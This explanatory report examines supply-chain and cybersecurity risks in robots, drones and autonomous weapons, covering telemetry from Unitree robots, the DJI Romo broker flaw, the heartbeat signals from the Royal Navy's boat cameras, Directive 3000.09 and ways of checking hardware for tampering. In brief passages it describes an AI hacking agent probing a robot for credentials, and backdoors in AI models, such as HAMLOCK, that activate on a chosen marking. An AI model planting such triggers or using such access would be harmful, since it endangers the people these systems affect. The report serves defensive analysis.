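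*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* concludes that Unitree has not consistently carried security improvements from one generation to the next. It contrasts the company with Boston Dynamics, whose robot dog Spot many people treat as a benchmark for security. But Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. A robot that few outsiders can afford to take apart will have fewer published flaws, regardless of how secure it is.

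In the short term, he advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. Isolation would limit what an intruder could reach after a UniPwn attack, but would not by itself stop the attack.

### What the Unitree G1 sends out

Unitree's G1 humanoid encrypts the messages it sends to outside servers. To read them, Mayoral-Vilches recorded the data inside the robot just before encryption, for ten minutes on 9 September 2025.

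*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that the robot sent a status message of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. The message listed battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt, the torque and temperature of each joint, the programs running and the load on the computer. The robot connected within five seconds of starting up and reconnected automatically if the link failed.

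The full report's summary claims that the G1 also sends audio, video and maps of its surroundings, but the recorded traffic does not confirm this. According to the shorter paper, the team could not verify the claim, but the robot's sensors and software could be used for surveillance. For example, one component can stream video to the cloud.

The amount of data is also far too small for continuous video. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another, about 215 kilobytes in all. Even a small, heavily compressed video stream of 500 kilobits a second would need 37.5 megabytes, roughly 175 times as much. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second would need 1.2 megabytes. The papers give a transmission rate of 1.03 megabits a second to the main server, but this probably describes brief bursts, because at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in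 ten minutes.

Ten minutes is a short sample, however, and a camera that was idle then could start later on command. The byte counts also leave out the robot's voice-chat program, which has its own connection to a third server. Two or three status messages total less than 15 kilobytes, so most of the 215 kilobytes was something else, perhaps connection overhead and update checks.

In a September 2025 statement, summarised in Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), Unitree said that its robots are offline unless the user connects them, and that they then send only basic information, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region. The contents of the recorded messages fit this description reasonably well, but Mayoral-Vilches places the servers in China's network infrastructure. An internet address registered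 to a Chinese company can belong to a computer in another country, so it is hard to determine the servers' location from their addresses alone. The location may also matter less than it seems, because the Chinese government can put pressure on a Chinese company wherever it keeps its data.

They also disagree about consent. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, request for consent or way to opt out. An owner who connects the robot to Wi-Fi has not necessarily agreed to let it send regular reports, though Unitree may regard the connection as permission.

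Owners cannot easily turn the reports off. The robot restarts the reporting program if someone stops it, and its settings are encrypted. Mayoral-Vilches believes Unitree designed these features to prevent interference, although engineers commonly make programs restart after a crash and encrypt settings to keep intruders out. He recommends blocking the connection at the firewall or, at sensitive sites, keeping the robot off all networks, which would also disable many of its functions. Unitree promised better permission controls.

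No one has shown that the manufacturer uses the G1's connection to spy, so it still looks like an undisclosed service channel. The connection matters mainly because the robot's update service uses the same kind, so the manufacturer can send code to the robot as well as collect data from it.

A hijacked robot might also be a way into the maker's servers. To test this, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI hacking agent on the onboard computer of Unitree's G1. The agent found a private key that any program on the robot could read. It tried to log in to Unitree's message broker without credentials and failed. The team prepared a login with the robot's credentials but did not use it, for ethical reasons, so it is unknown how far an intruder could have gone.

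### The DJI Romo and its shared message broker

The credentials for one Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner from the Chinese drone maker DJI, gave access to thousands of others. In early 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the security token that proved he owned it (Lichtenberg, 2026).

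When Azdoufal's program connected, nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded. He could watch their cameras, listen through their microphones and see floor plans of their owners' homes. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) reports that he could also pick out a particular robot by its 14-digit serial number. Each vacuum was sending its serial number and cleaning status every three seconds, according to The Verge's original report, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026). Android Authority notes that DJI's portable power stations also showed up.

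DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's message broker. The broker checked that a user was a genuine customer, but not which topics that customer was allowed to read. Any logged-in user could subscribe to every topic at once and receive messages from every connected device.

Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, which alerted DJI. DJI said it had already discovered the problem in late January and released automatic fixes on 8 and 10 February. It told Popular Science that the problem was resolved (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*). Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* reports that some flaws remained after those fixes, including a way to view video without the owner's PIN and a second serious flaw that Azdoufal and The Verge did not describe publicly.

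This was a vulnerability in a documented service that lets customers view their vacuum's camera through an app, and the missing check looks like an ordinary mistake. The mistake was on DJI's servers, so an owner who took a Romo apart and examined every chip and file would have found nothing wrong. An owner's only protection would have been to disconnect the vacuum. Azdoufal was a hobbyist with one vacuum and an AI assistant, which suggests that finding such a flaw now takes little skill or money.

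### Cameras on the Royal Navy's drone boats

The Royal Navy's boats are K3 Scouts, uncrewed vessels about 8.4 metres long from the British firm Kraken Technology Group. The navy ordered 20 in March 2026, according to *UK MoD plays down leak fears over China-linked K3 USV cameras* (Singsit, 2026). The camera supplier's name is not public.

The *Telegraph* first reported in August that the cameras were sending heartbeat signals to China. The Ministry of Defence confirmed that a routine cyber vulnerability assessment had found a problem with one of the boat's subsystems. The ministry told Newdick that the camera supplier had earlier given assurances about security, but it would not say what they were (Newdick, 2026, *Chinese Components In Royal Navy's New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*).

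Kraken described the cameras as "NDAA-compliant", a reference to US defence law that restricts equipment from certain manufacturers, many of them Chinese. It acknowledged that the cameras contained a few parts from outside the United Kingdom. A camera can comply with the law and still contain Chinese parts from a company the law does not cover, so the label did not reliably indicate whether the camera would contact China.

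The *Telegraph* said the ministry cut the cameras off from the internet after the discovery. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied this to Singsit. It said its investigation had found no evidence that anyone had accessed or compromised its data or systems, or that any data had left them. Kraken said it and the navy had carried out a full audit and closed any potential vulnerabilities.

The ministry's statement seems to conflict with the fact that heartbeats left the boats. Newdick suggests that the ministry may not count a camera's status signals as its own data. If so, the finding of no compromise does not cover these signals. The ministry has not published the investigation, so outsiders cannot check how far back its records went or whether it examined the cameras' firmware.

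The public evidence is of heartbeat signals, and nobody has produced evidence that the cameras sent pictures. Some politicians claimed much more. Alicia Kearns, the opposition's security spokesperson, said the cameras had recorded special forces' faces and training while data flowed to China. The *Telegraph* did report that special forces were to use the boats in the Persian Gulf.

ThePrint's *UK steps up scrutiny of defense supply chain after China scare* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that ministry officials were then checking whether other contractors used cameras from the same supplier. They had also reminded suppliers to meet the security terms in their contracts, but had decided against a full audit of the industry. Some officials worried that the ministry had been lucky to find the signals.

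A full audit would be hard on small firms. Daryl Flack, a security adviser to the British government, told Page that a ten-person start-up cannot trace every component the way a large contractor can (*Chinese tech in Royal Navy drones exposes UK defence supply chain dilemma*, 2026). Page describes a shared catalogue of pre-tested parts as one possible answer. The parts would need retesting whenever their firmware changed.

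The heartbeats most likely came from an undisclosed service channel. Commercial cameras often contact the manufacturer's server so that customers can view footage remotely, and whoever built the navy's cameras may have left that feature on. The heartbeats could also have been a deliberate attempt to track the boats, but no published evidence supports this. To settle the question, an investigator would need the camera's firmware, a record of its traffic and some information about who ran the server.

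### What a heartbeat can reveal

Every heartbeat carries a network address, which gives the device's rough location. An address on an office network may point to a town, while one on a satellite link may identify only the satellite company. The IET, a British engineering institution, notes that some devices also include their exact position in the message. Defence officials confirmed to Bloomberg that the K3 signals could reveal where the boats were and whether they were in use.

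An observer can learn more from a series of heartbeats than from a single one. Suppose that 20 cameras normally stop sending heartbeats every evening. One week, 12 of them keep sending all night, stop for ten days and then resume on a network in another country. Without seeing any pictures, an observer could guess that the boats carrying those 12 cameras had gone abroad. Gavin Knapp of the security firm Bridewell told Page that repeated signals, combined with other sources, could help to show when a force deploys its equipment, repairs it and uses it most. He was describing heartbeats in general, and nobody has shown that the K3 signals revealed any of this.

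A heartbeat message has little room for other data. A 100-byte message sent every minute adds up to 144 kilobytes a day, about the size of one small photograph. Flack said that exposing people's faces would require video, still images or information derived from them. An investigator can therefore learn a good deal from the volume of traffic, even if the traffic is encrypted.

The connection may still be able to carry more than the heartbeat. If the server can reply, it might send a command or an update that makes a camera start sending pictures after a year of sending only status messages. An investigator who finds a harmless heartbeat therefore has to work out how the device would respond to a different reply. Cutting the camera off from the internet, as the ministry reportedly did, removes that risk.

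### China's warning about its own drones

Chinese officials also worry about foreign access to their machines. In August 2026, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that foreign spy agencies were targeting drones that connect through 4G and 5G networks. Chinese companies use these drones to deliver goods, inspect equipment and spray crops. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the ministry said these agencies could plant malicious code in drones through the supply chain and turn them into "data sentinels" that continuously send information abroad.

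The ministry described planted code only as a possibility, and the incident it reported was an ordinary break-in. A large Chinese company noticed unusual cross-border traffic from the platform it used to manage inspection drones. Intruders using several foreign IP addresses had exploited flaws to bypass the login and had viewed inspection records, flight logs and equipment lists. The ministry said it helped the company block them.

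The ministry did not identify the company, the drone maker or the foreign agency, and a foreign internet address is weak evidence of who was using it. The ministry described a vulnerability in a management server, as with the Romo, not a backdoor in a drone. It warned that anyone who broke into such a platform could gain control of its critical functions, including sending flight commands.

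## Why lethal functions raise the risk

An intruder who takes over an inspection drone can read its records or crash it. If the drone is armed, the intruder could use the same access to kill someone. Sensing, identification, aiming, firing and aborting are all lethal functions, because the use of deadly force depends on each of them. A compromised camera or abort circuit can do as much harm as a compromised firing mechanism.

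### From sensing to aborting

A compromised sensor can hide a target or show it in the wrong place. Suppose a camera passes on its pictures half a second late. A lorry travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 7.5 metres in that time, so a weapon aimed at the lorry might hit the road or a car behind it. Each picture would look normal to anyone who examined it, because the pictures themselves are unaltered.

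At the identification stage, a compromise can make the weapon miss a real target or choose a wrong one. Even a low error rate can produce many wrong choices because most of what a weapon sees is not a target. Suppose a drone examines 10,000 vehicles, of which ten are military. If it mistakes 0.1 percent of the civilian vehicles for military ones, it flags about ten of them, equal to the number of real targets. If tampering raises that rate to 1 percent, it flags about 100. The drone's overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, and the owner would need roughly 1,000 trials before the change and 1,000 after it to detect the difference reliably. A backdoor like HAMLOCK, which activates only when a chosen marking is in view, would be even harder to notice.

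After a person approves a target, the weapon has to follow that object from one picture to the next. A tracking fault at this stage can shift it to a neighbouring object, and the earlier approval offers no protection against that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives two examples of weapons that can operate on their own at this stage. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that explodes on its target, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal.

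A compromise can stop a weapon from firing or let it fire without permission. A failure to fire can also be deadly, for example on a ship that relies on automatic guns to stop incoming missiles. Permission may depend on software and operating rules. Just Security argues that Altius drones, made by the American firm Anduril, could plausibly count as autonomous weapons. But it also cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said an operator must make the final decision to attack. If software enforces this rule, altered software could remove it. There is no sign that anyone has done this to an Altius.

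An abort command has to reach the weapon's radio, pass through its computer and change what the motors or the warhead do. A fault at any of those points can let the attack continue. Crews have less reason to use the abort function than any other, so a fault could go unnoticed for a long time. An attacker might also use false abort commands to call off every attack.

Engineers often design a machine to stop if its components produce conflicting outputs, which works well for a delivery robot. An armed machine may have no state that is safe for everyone. A missile that continues its attack may kill civilians, while an interceptor that shuts down exposes the people it was defending. The US Department of Defense accepts this trade-off in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims to reduce unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean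 to target) to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

### Why an armed machine is a bigger risk

Nobody can reverse a death caused by a compromised weapon, whereas ZBT could withdraw its router firmware and a hospital can unplug a patient monitor. An armed drone that explodes on impact also destroys much of the evidence of tampering, including its chips and firmware. Investigators would have to compare surviving drones from the same batch, which might contain nothing unusual if the attacker had altered only a few.

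Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for their speed, but that speed leaves a person less time to notice a fault. A drone that dives at 40 metres a second from 400 metres away hits its target in ten seconds. If the operator needs six seconds to notice a fault and decide what to do, four seconds remain for the abort command to work. Anduril describes teams of drones under a single operator. An operator who spends five seconds on each of 20 drones needs 100 seconds to check them all once.

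American doctrine is moving towards less time for each decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes revised targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without publishing them. Under these principles, AI systems would start actions while people monitor the systems, and less time would pass between detecting a target and firing at it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts could be true, since the new chapter in the principles covers the future of targeting and the official was describing present practice.

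An adversary also has more to gain from compromising a weapon than a household appliance. Disabling an enemy's drones on the first day of a war might be worth years of preparation, which makes slow and expensive attacks on chips more plausible against weapons than against other products. Such an attack works best the first time, because the owner will probably ground the fleet and investigate after the first failure. A patient attacker would therefore wait to trigger it until it mattered most, so years of trouble-free service are weak evidence that a fleet has not been compromised.

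An attacker may want to cause a diplomatic incident rather than win a battle. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter about Directive 3000.09 that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. He argued that this gives adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems and cause such an incident deliberately. The attacker would need only one weapon to hit the wrong target in a host country, and the United States would have difficulty proving that it had not made a mistake. Gallego cited no case in which this had happened.

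### One failure at a time or 1,000 at once

Identical machines can all fail for the same reason, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. Take a fleet of 1,000 identical drones, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any mission. If the faults are independent, the average number of failures is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 per mission

Now suppose the drones have no independent faults but all contain the same hidden function, whose trigger has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring on any mission. This fleet also averages one failure per mission, but all 1,000 drones fail together on about one mission in 1,000, and none fail on the rest.

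| | Independent faults | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails on a mission | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail on a mission | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on a mission | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 100 missions without any failure | Practically zero | 90% |

A commander can deal with independent faults by sending a few spare drones, but spares don't help against a shared trigger because they contain it too. The fleet with the hidden function also looks more reliable for most of its life. After 100 missions, the owner of the fleet with independent faults has seen about 100 failures and learned from them, while the owner of the fleet with the hidden function has a 90 percent chance of having seen none.

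The example understates the risk from the second fleet because it assumes the function is triggered at random. If an attacker can choose when to activate it, the timing will be deliberate, and the average over many missions will mean very little.

Mixing designs helps. If half the fleet has different parts and each half has an independent 0.1 percent risk of failing, the average is still one failure per mission, but the chance of losing all 1,000 drones at once falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million. However, the chance of losing at least 500 doubles to about one in 500. Mixing works only if the two designs share no compromised part or software, and CNA's work on flight controllers suggests that a buyer should not assume this.

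The United States intends to field many more such machines. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and called for large numbers of cheap autonomous systems alongside expensive weapons (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The command is due to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Mass production tends to use standard parts, which would increase the common-cause risk. Hegseth also wants frequent redesign, which might reduce that risk by producing more variety.

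### Weapons without a radio link

An autonomous weapon that needs no radio link is safer from remote access. Nobody can steer it through a stolen cloud account, send it a malicious update in flight or locate it from a heartbeat signal like those from the cameras on the Royal Navy's K3 Scout boats. An enemy also cannot stop it by jamming its control link, which is the main military attraction.

Russia may already have a lethal autonomous weapon. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian drone first used in February 2025, as autonomous. According to Just Security, it can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets without an operator. An older, more doubtful example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts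 concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

Without a link, the weapon depends only on its onboard parts. If someone has altered its camera, accelerator or model, no outside computer can check its choices against better information, and no operator can see that it has turned towards the wrong vehicle. An abort command may not reach it, and a hidden function with an onboard trigger, such as a counter, can still activate.

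A drone described as having "no radio link" can still receive data or signals from outside. Someone has to load its target information and software before launch, usually from another computer, which may be connected to a network. Many drones also carry a satellite-navigation receiver, which picks up outside signals even if the drone transmits nothing. A buyer who removes the documented radio may not know about a hidden one.

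Limits on time and area offer partial protection. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input before continuing. A weapon with no link to an operator must break off by itself. These limits protect against a compromised main computer only if something else enforces them, such as a separate timer from another supplier that can disable the warhead. They offer no protection if the compromised computer also keeps the time and calculates the position.

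The safer design therefore depends on the attacker. Removing the radio link clearly improves security against an outsider who has never had physical access to the weapon. But if a supplier has already altered the weapon, a well-protected link may do more good than harm because it gives the operator a last chance to intervene, unless the same supplier made the radio.

### Exploding pagers, drone goggles and drone malware

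The clearest evidence that someone can turn a supply chain into a weapon involves simple devices. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese authorities initially counted at least 37 dead over the two days, including two children, and about 3,000 wounded.

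Israeli agents hid explosives in the pagers before delivery. Israel at first neither confirmed nor denied responsibility, but in November 2024 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the operation. Like a compromised chip, the pagers had a trigger (an incoming message) and a payload (the explosion).

Reuters reported in October 2024 that Hezbollah had checked pagers for tampering by passing them through airport scanners, which did not set off an alarm. A Hezbollah source also told the agency that the batteries ran down faster than expected, but this apparently caused no serious concern. The battery drain was a clue to the tampering in this case, though most weak batteries have an ordinary cause.

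The brand names on the devices were little help in identifying who had made them. Gold Apollo, the Taiwanese firm whose brand was on the pagers, said a company in Budapest had made them under licence. Hungary's government said that company was an intermediary with no factory in the country. Icom, the Japanese firm named on the walkie-talkies, said it had stopped making that model about ten years earlier.

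The legality of the attack is still disputed. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that attacking thousands of people at once, without knowing who held the devices or where they were, violated international law. Defenders of the operation argue that it was unusually precise because Hezbollah had bought the devices for its own members. But the attackers could not see whether a member was carrying his pager or who else was near it.

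The evidence is thinner for a case in Russia. In February 2025, the Russian state news agency TASS and military channels on Telegram reported that drone pilots' video goggles had exploded when switched on, injuring several pilots. The goggles had reportedly reached the troops as donated aid. The accounts treating this as Ukrainian sabotage came from the Russian side of the war, and no outside laboratory appears to have published an examination of the goggles. The story is plausible, especially after the pagers, but it remains uncertain how many devices were altered and by whom.

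The third case involves software. In April 2025, Forbes reported on a Russian social media video claiming that captured Ukrainian drones contained malware. The malware could reportedly damage the port used to reprogram a drone, prevent reprogramming or reveal the position of a Russian who reused the drone. If the claim is true, Ukraine planted the code in its own drones in case the enemy captured them. This differs from the usual supply-chain compromise, which deceives a buyer, although captured equipment is also a source of supply for an army that reuses it. The public evidence is mainly the video, and the report did not establish that the malware had killed anyone.

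None of these cases involved AI. The pagers show that an attacker can use a supply chain to injure or kill, as do the goggles if the reports are accurate. The drone malware shows at most that combatants hide code in equipment they expect an enemy to use. There is no public, confirmed case of someone tampering with an autonomous weapon's parts so that its AI chose the wrong target.

Israel had to add explosives to otherwise harmless pagers and get the explosives past inspection. A weapon already contains explosives that its owner expects to find, so an attacker would only have to change when or where they go off. The pager attack also showed the common-cause risk, since thousands of devices from the same source exploded at almost the same time.

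### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive's definition of "failure" includes enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain". The first version, from 2012, contained similar wording, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

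The main requirements that bear on a tampered weapon are:

- **Testing.** The armed service responsible for the weapon must check its hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. It must also repeat cybersecurity tests as development proceeds.
- **Security.** The weapon needs cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures that match the possible consequences of an unintended attack or outside interference.
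- **Human control.** Operators must get clear information about the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- **Later changes.** After initial operational testing, the service must test further changes to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. It must also monitor the weapon for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

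Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised defences, such as a ship's automatic guns against incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate testing rules still apply. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it may not cover a surveillance drone that finds targets for other weapons.

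These requirements are sensible, but they would not reliably expose a hidden function. The rule on later changes works only if the service knows about the change, so it can miss a chip that a supplier secretly substitutes. In Pentagon usage, "anti-tamper" mainly means stopping an enemy from taking apart a captured weapon to copy it, not detecting a part that was bad before assembly. The directive leaves the detailed methods to other Pentagon instructions and does not itself require a list of components or an inspection of chips. Such a list would be hard to compile because federal purchasing data gives little insight into most of the Pentagon's suppliers, according to a 2025 GAO finding reported by Naval Technology.

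Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That would be very useful if a hidden function were discovered in its software. But because the weapon must accept new code quickly, someone who stole the signing key could also install their own code quickly.

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the current public text took effect in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it again within 90 days, by 3 September, with a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

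It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and Vincent's December article on the new command does not mention a revised directive. The 2023 requirements may therefore have changed or may soon change.

Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can stop an honest supplier from keeping an undisclosed service channel, and gives the government a remedy if it finds one. But a contract, like the assurances the Royal Navy had from its camera supplier, will not stop a dishonest supplier or reveal that someone has deceived an honest one.

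### Cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the office that independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office sets testing standards for autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and assesses the results. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30.

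GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the effects. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to Military Times. It had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. The office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025.

Even with the shorter list, each person has more to do. The office had about 2.1 programmes for each civilian post before the cuts. It now has 3.8 with 45 posts, and would have 5.8 with 30. These figures are rough because the posts include administrative staff. Employees told GAO they had to take on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know well. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

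The office also lost senior civilians who could deal with military leaders on more equal terms. GAO found that this affected how relevant the armed services considered the office (quoted in Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

GAO found that some programmes behind the fall from 265 to 173 had finished testing, ended or merged, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. The fall therefore does not mean that 92 weapons lost necessary supervision. GAO warned that weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undetected faults, but it did not identify any that had done so.

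Hegseth defends the changes by arguing that slow purchasing also gets people killed. He has said he intends to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations, and his order projected savings of $300 million a year. Troops who wait years for a thoroughly tested drone may face an enemy who already has thousands. The argument is stronger for ordinary defects, which soldiers can discover and report, than for a hidden function that an attacker is saving for later.

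Programmes on the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes may get the least independent scrutiny. In February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one of these routes, the "middle tier" of acquisition. Staff warned GAO that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests required by law. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whichever route a service chooses, but the service may be the only one to assess the results.

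The effect of the cuts on supply-chain compromise is harder to judge. Operational tests measure whether a weapon performs well, and even a fully staffed office would probably miss a trojan with a rare trigger. The office set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most other teams, which may help. But GAO's interviews revealed gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. Those gaps might make it hard for the office to distinguish a planted fault from enemy interference.

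Monitoring after delivery could catch some faults that testing misses. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including target-identification systems. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still add monitoring.

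## How hardware is checked for tampering

Trials like the Pentagon's test whether a machine works. A buyer who suspects tampering has to look inside the machine, usually starting with cheap checks that leave it usable before paying for ones that may destroy it.

### Opening the device

An inspector takes off the cover, photographs both sides of every circuit board and looks up the markings on each chip. The inspector then compares the parts with the maker's parts list or another unit of the same model. The FCC also publishes interior photographs of many radio devices it has authorised, which can help with the comparison. A skilled technician can usually inspect a small robot in a day or two, but the work voids the warranty and sometimes ruins the robot.

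A teardown is the best way to find an extra radio. A cellular modem needs power and an antenna, so it is hard to hide from someone who has the case open. But if someone tampered with only a few units, one clean unit is weak evidence that the rest of the delivery is clean, so a careful inspector opens units from several shipments.

The label on a chip does not prove what is inside, and some changes to a board are almost invisible. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) notes that automated cameras help find surface flaws such as bad soldering. But an attacker could thin a copper track so that it ages faster and eventually breaks, and the change in its resistance might be too small for an inspection to detect.

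Electrical measurements can reveal some changes that cameras miss. At certain frequencies, any board's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, is unusually sensitive to small alterations. *ChipletQuake* (2025) explains that an added part or a rerouted connection can measurably shift the impedance at these frequencies. The inspector needs a board known to be clean for comparison and cannot tell from the shift what caused it.

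### Analysing the firmware

The inspector can download firmware from the maker's website or copy it from the device's flash memory, but it is best to do both and compare the copies. If the code in both has the same hash, nobody has altered it since the maker released it. The comparison has to leave out settings and serial numbers, which legitimately differ between units.

Reading firmware directly from the memory chip with outside equipment is safer than copying it through the running device, because malicious firmware could return a clean file while the device keeps running the altered one.

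Software tools then unpack the firmware and list its programs, stored passwords, encryption keys and internet addresses. They also flag components with known vulnerabilities. The scan may take only minutes, but working out what an unfamiliar program does can take an expert days or weeks, because the file contains machine instructions rather than the more readable code the engineers wrote.

This kind of work exposed the hidden programs in ZBT's routers. It is less reliable for showing intent. CISA and Claroty examined the same function in the Contec patient monitor and disagreed about why it was there.

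Firmware analysis misses code that the inspector cannot read. Some makers encrypt their firmware, and many small controllers block attempts to copy their memory. Inspectors can read an AI model only as a long list of numbers, from which they can tell little about how the model will behave when a particular marking comes into view.

### Monitoring network and radio traffic

To check a device's network traffic, an inspector connects it to an isolated network and records everything it sends and receives. The recording shows which addresses the device contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges. Ordinary computers can do the recording, so the main requirement is time.

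The recording has to last longer than the gaps between messages. The ten-minute recording of the G1 humanoid was long enough to catch status messages sent every five minutes, but would have had only about a 0.1 percent chance of catching a message sent once a week. If a device sends messages at random times, 30 days apart on average, an inspector needs to record for about 90 days to have a 95 percent chance of catching one.

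Testers should also put the device through everything it will do in service, including charging, restarting, pairing with a phone and losing its connection. Setting its clock forward may trigger a function programmed to start on a certain date. A satellite-navigation simulator can make the device behave as though it were in another country.

A network recording misses a hidden cellular radio because the radio does not use the inspector's network. To find one, the inspector can put the device in a shielded room and watch for transmissions with a spectrum analyser, which displays radio signals across a range of frequencies. The shielding blocks signals from cell towers, so the radio may transmit as it searches for a network. A radio that only listens, or stays off until a set date, could still go undetected.

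Encryption hides what the messages say, unless the inspector can record the data inside the device first, as Mayoral-Vilches did on the G1.

Despite these gaps, monitoring is a worthwhile defence against spying, as the heartbeat signals from the Royal Navy's drone boats show. It will not reveal sabotage that works without a connection.

### Measuring power use and emissions

A chip's power use changes with the work it is doing. An inspector can run the same task on a trusted chip and a suspect one and compare their power use over time. Extra instructions or circuits may show up in this comparison even when both chips produce the same output.

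Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, tested whether a small microcontroller's power use could reveal altered firmware. They chose this chip because a drone might use one like it to arm the motors, monitor the battery and enforce safety limits, while investigators concentrate on the main processor. They recorded the chip's power use 2,000 times as it encrypted data with clean firmware, and used 1,600 of the recordings to train an AI model to recognise normal power use. Then they loaded altered firmware onto the same chip and recorded it another 2,000 times.

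The model flagged 93.2 percent of the recordings from the altered firmware, with a threshold set to flag 1 percent of clean ones. When the team tested four malicious changes separately, the results varied widely:

| Change to the firmware | Recordings flagged at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Extra calculation when the input starts with a chosen byte | 100% |
| Extra delay after encryption | 99.8% |
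| One wrong bit in each encrypted message | 52.6% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% |

The model missed the hidden command because the test never used it. The team had included the command to show that power measurement can check only code that runs during the test. The 100 percent result is also hard to interpret, because only one random input in 256 would start with the chosen byte. Either the tests used that byte often, or the added check changed the power trace by itself.

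All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the experiment does not show that the model can distinguish tampering from normal differences between clean chips. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing on more devices.

The main advantage of power measurements is speed. Recording them took minutes and training the model took tens of minutes, whereas X-ray scans or destructive analysis can take hours to weeks for each part. A buyer could use power measurements to choose which chips to send to a laboratory. If a shipment of 10,000 chips contained five altered ones and the 93.2 percent rate held, the laboratory would receive about 105 chips, including about five altered ones. The buyer would need to retrain the model for each type of chip, and probably after each firmware change.

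A trojan that is small compared with the chip may barely change the power trace. Ahmed and colleagues reported that an AI accelerator containing their trojan drew within 9 milliwatts of the clean version's 1.6 to 2.1 watts, a difference of about half a percent. That figure compares overall power, so a moment-by-moment recording might reveal the trojan more clearly, especially while it was active.

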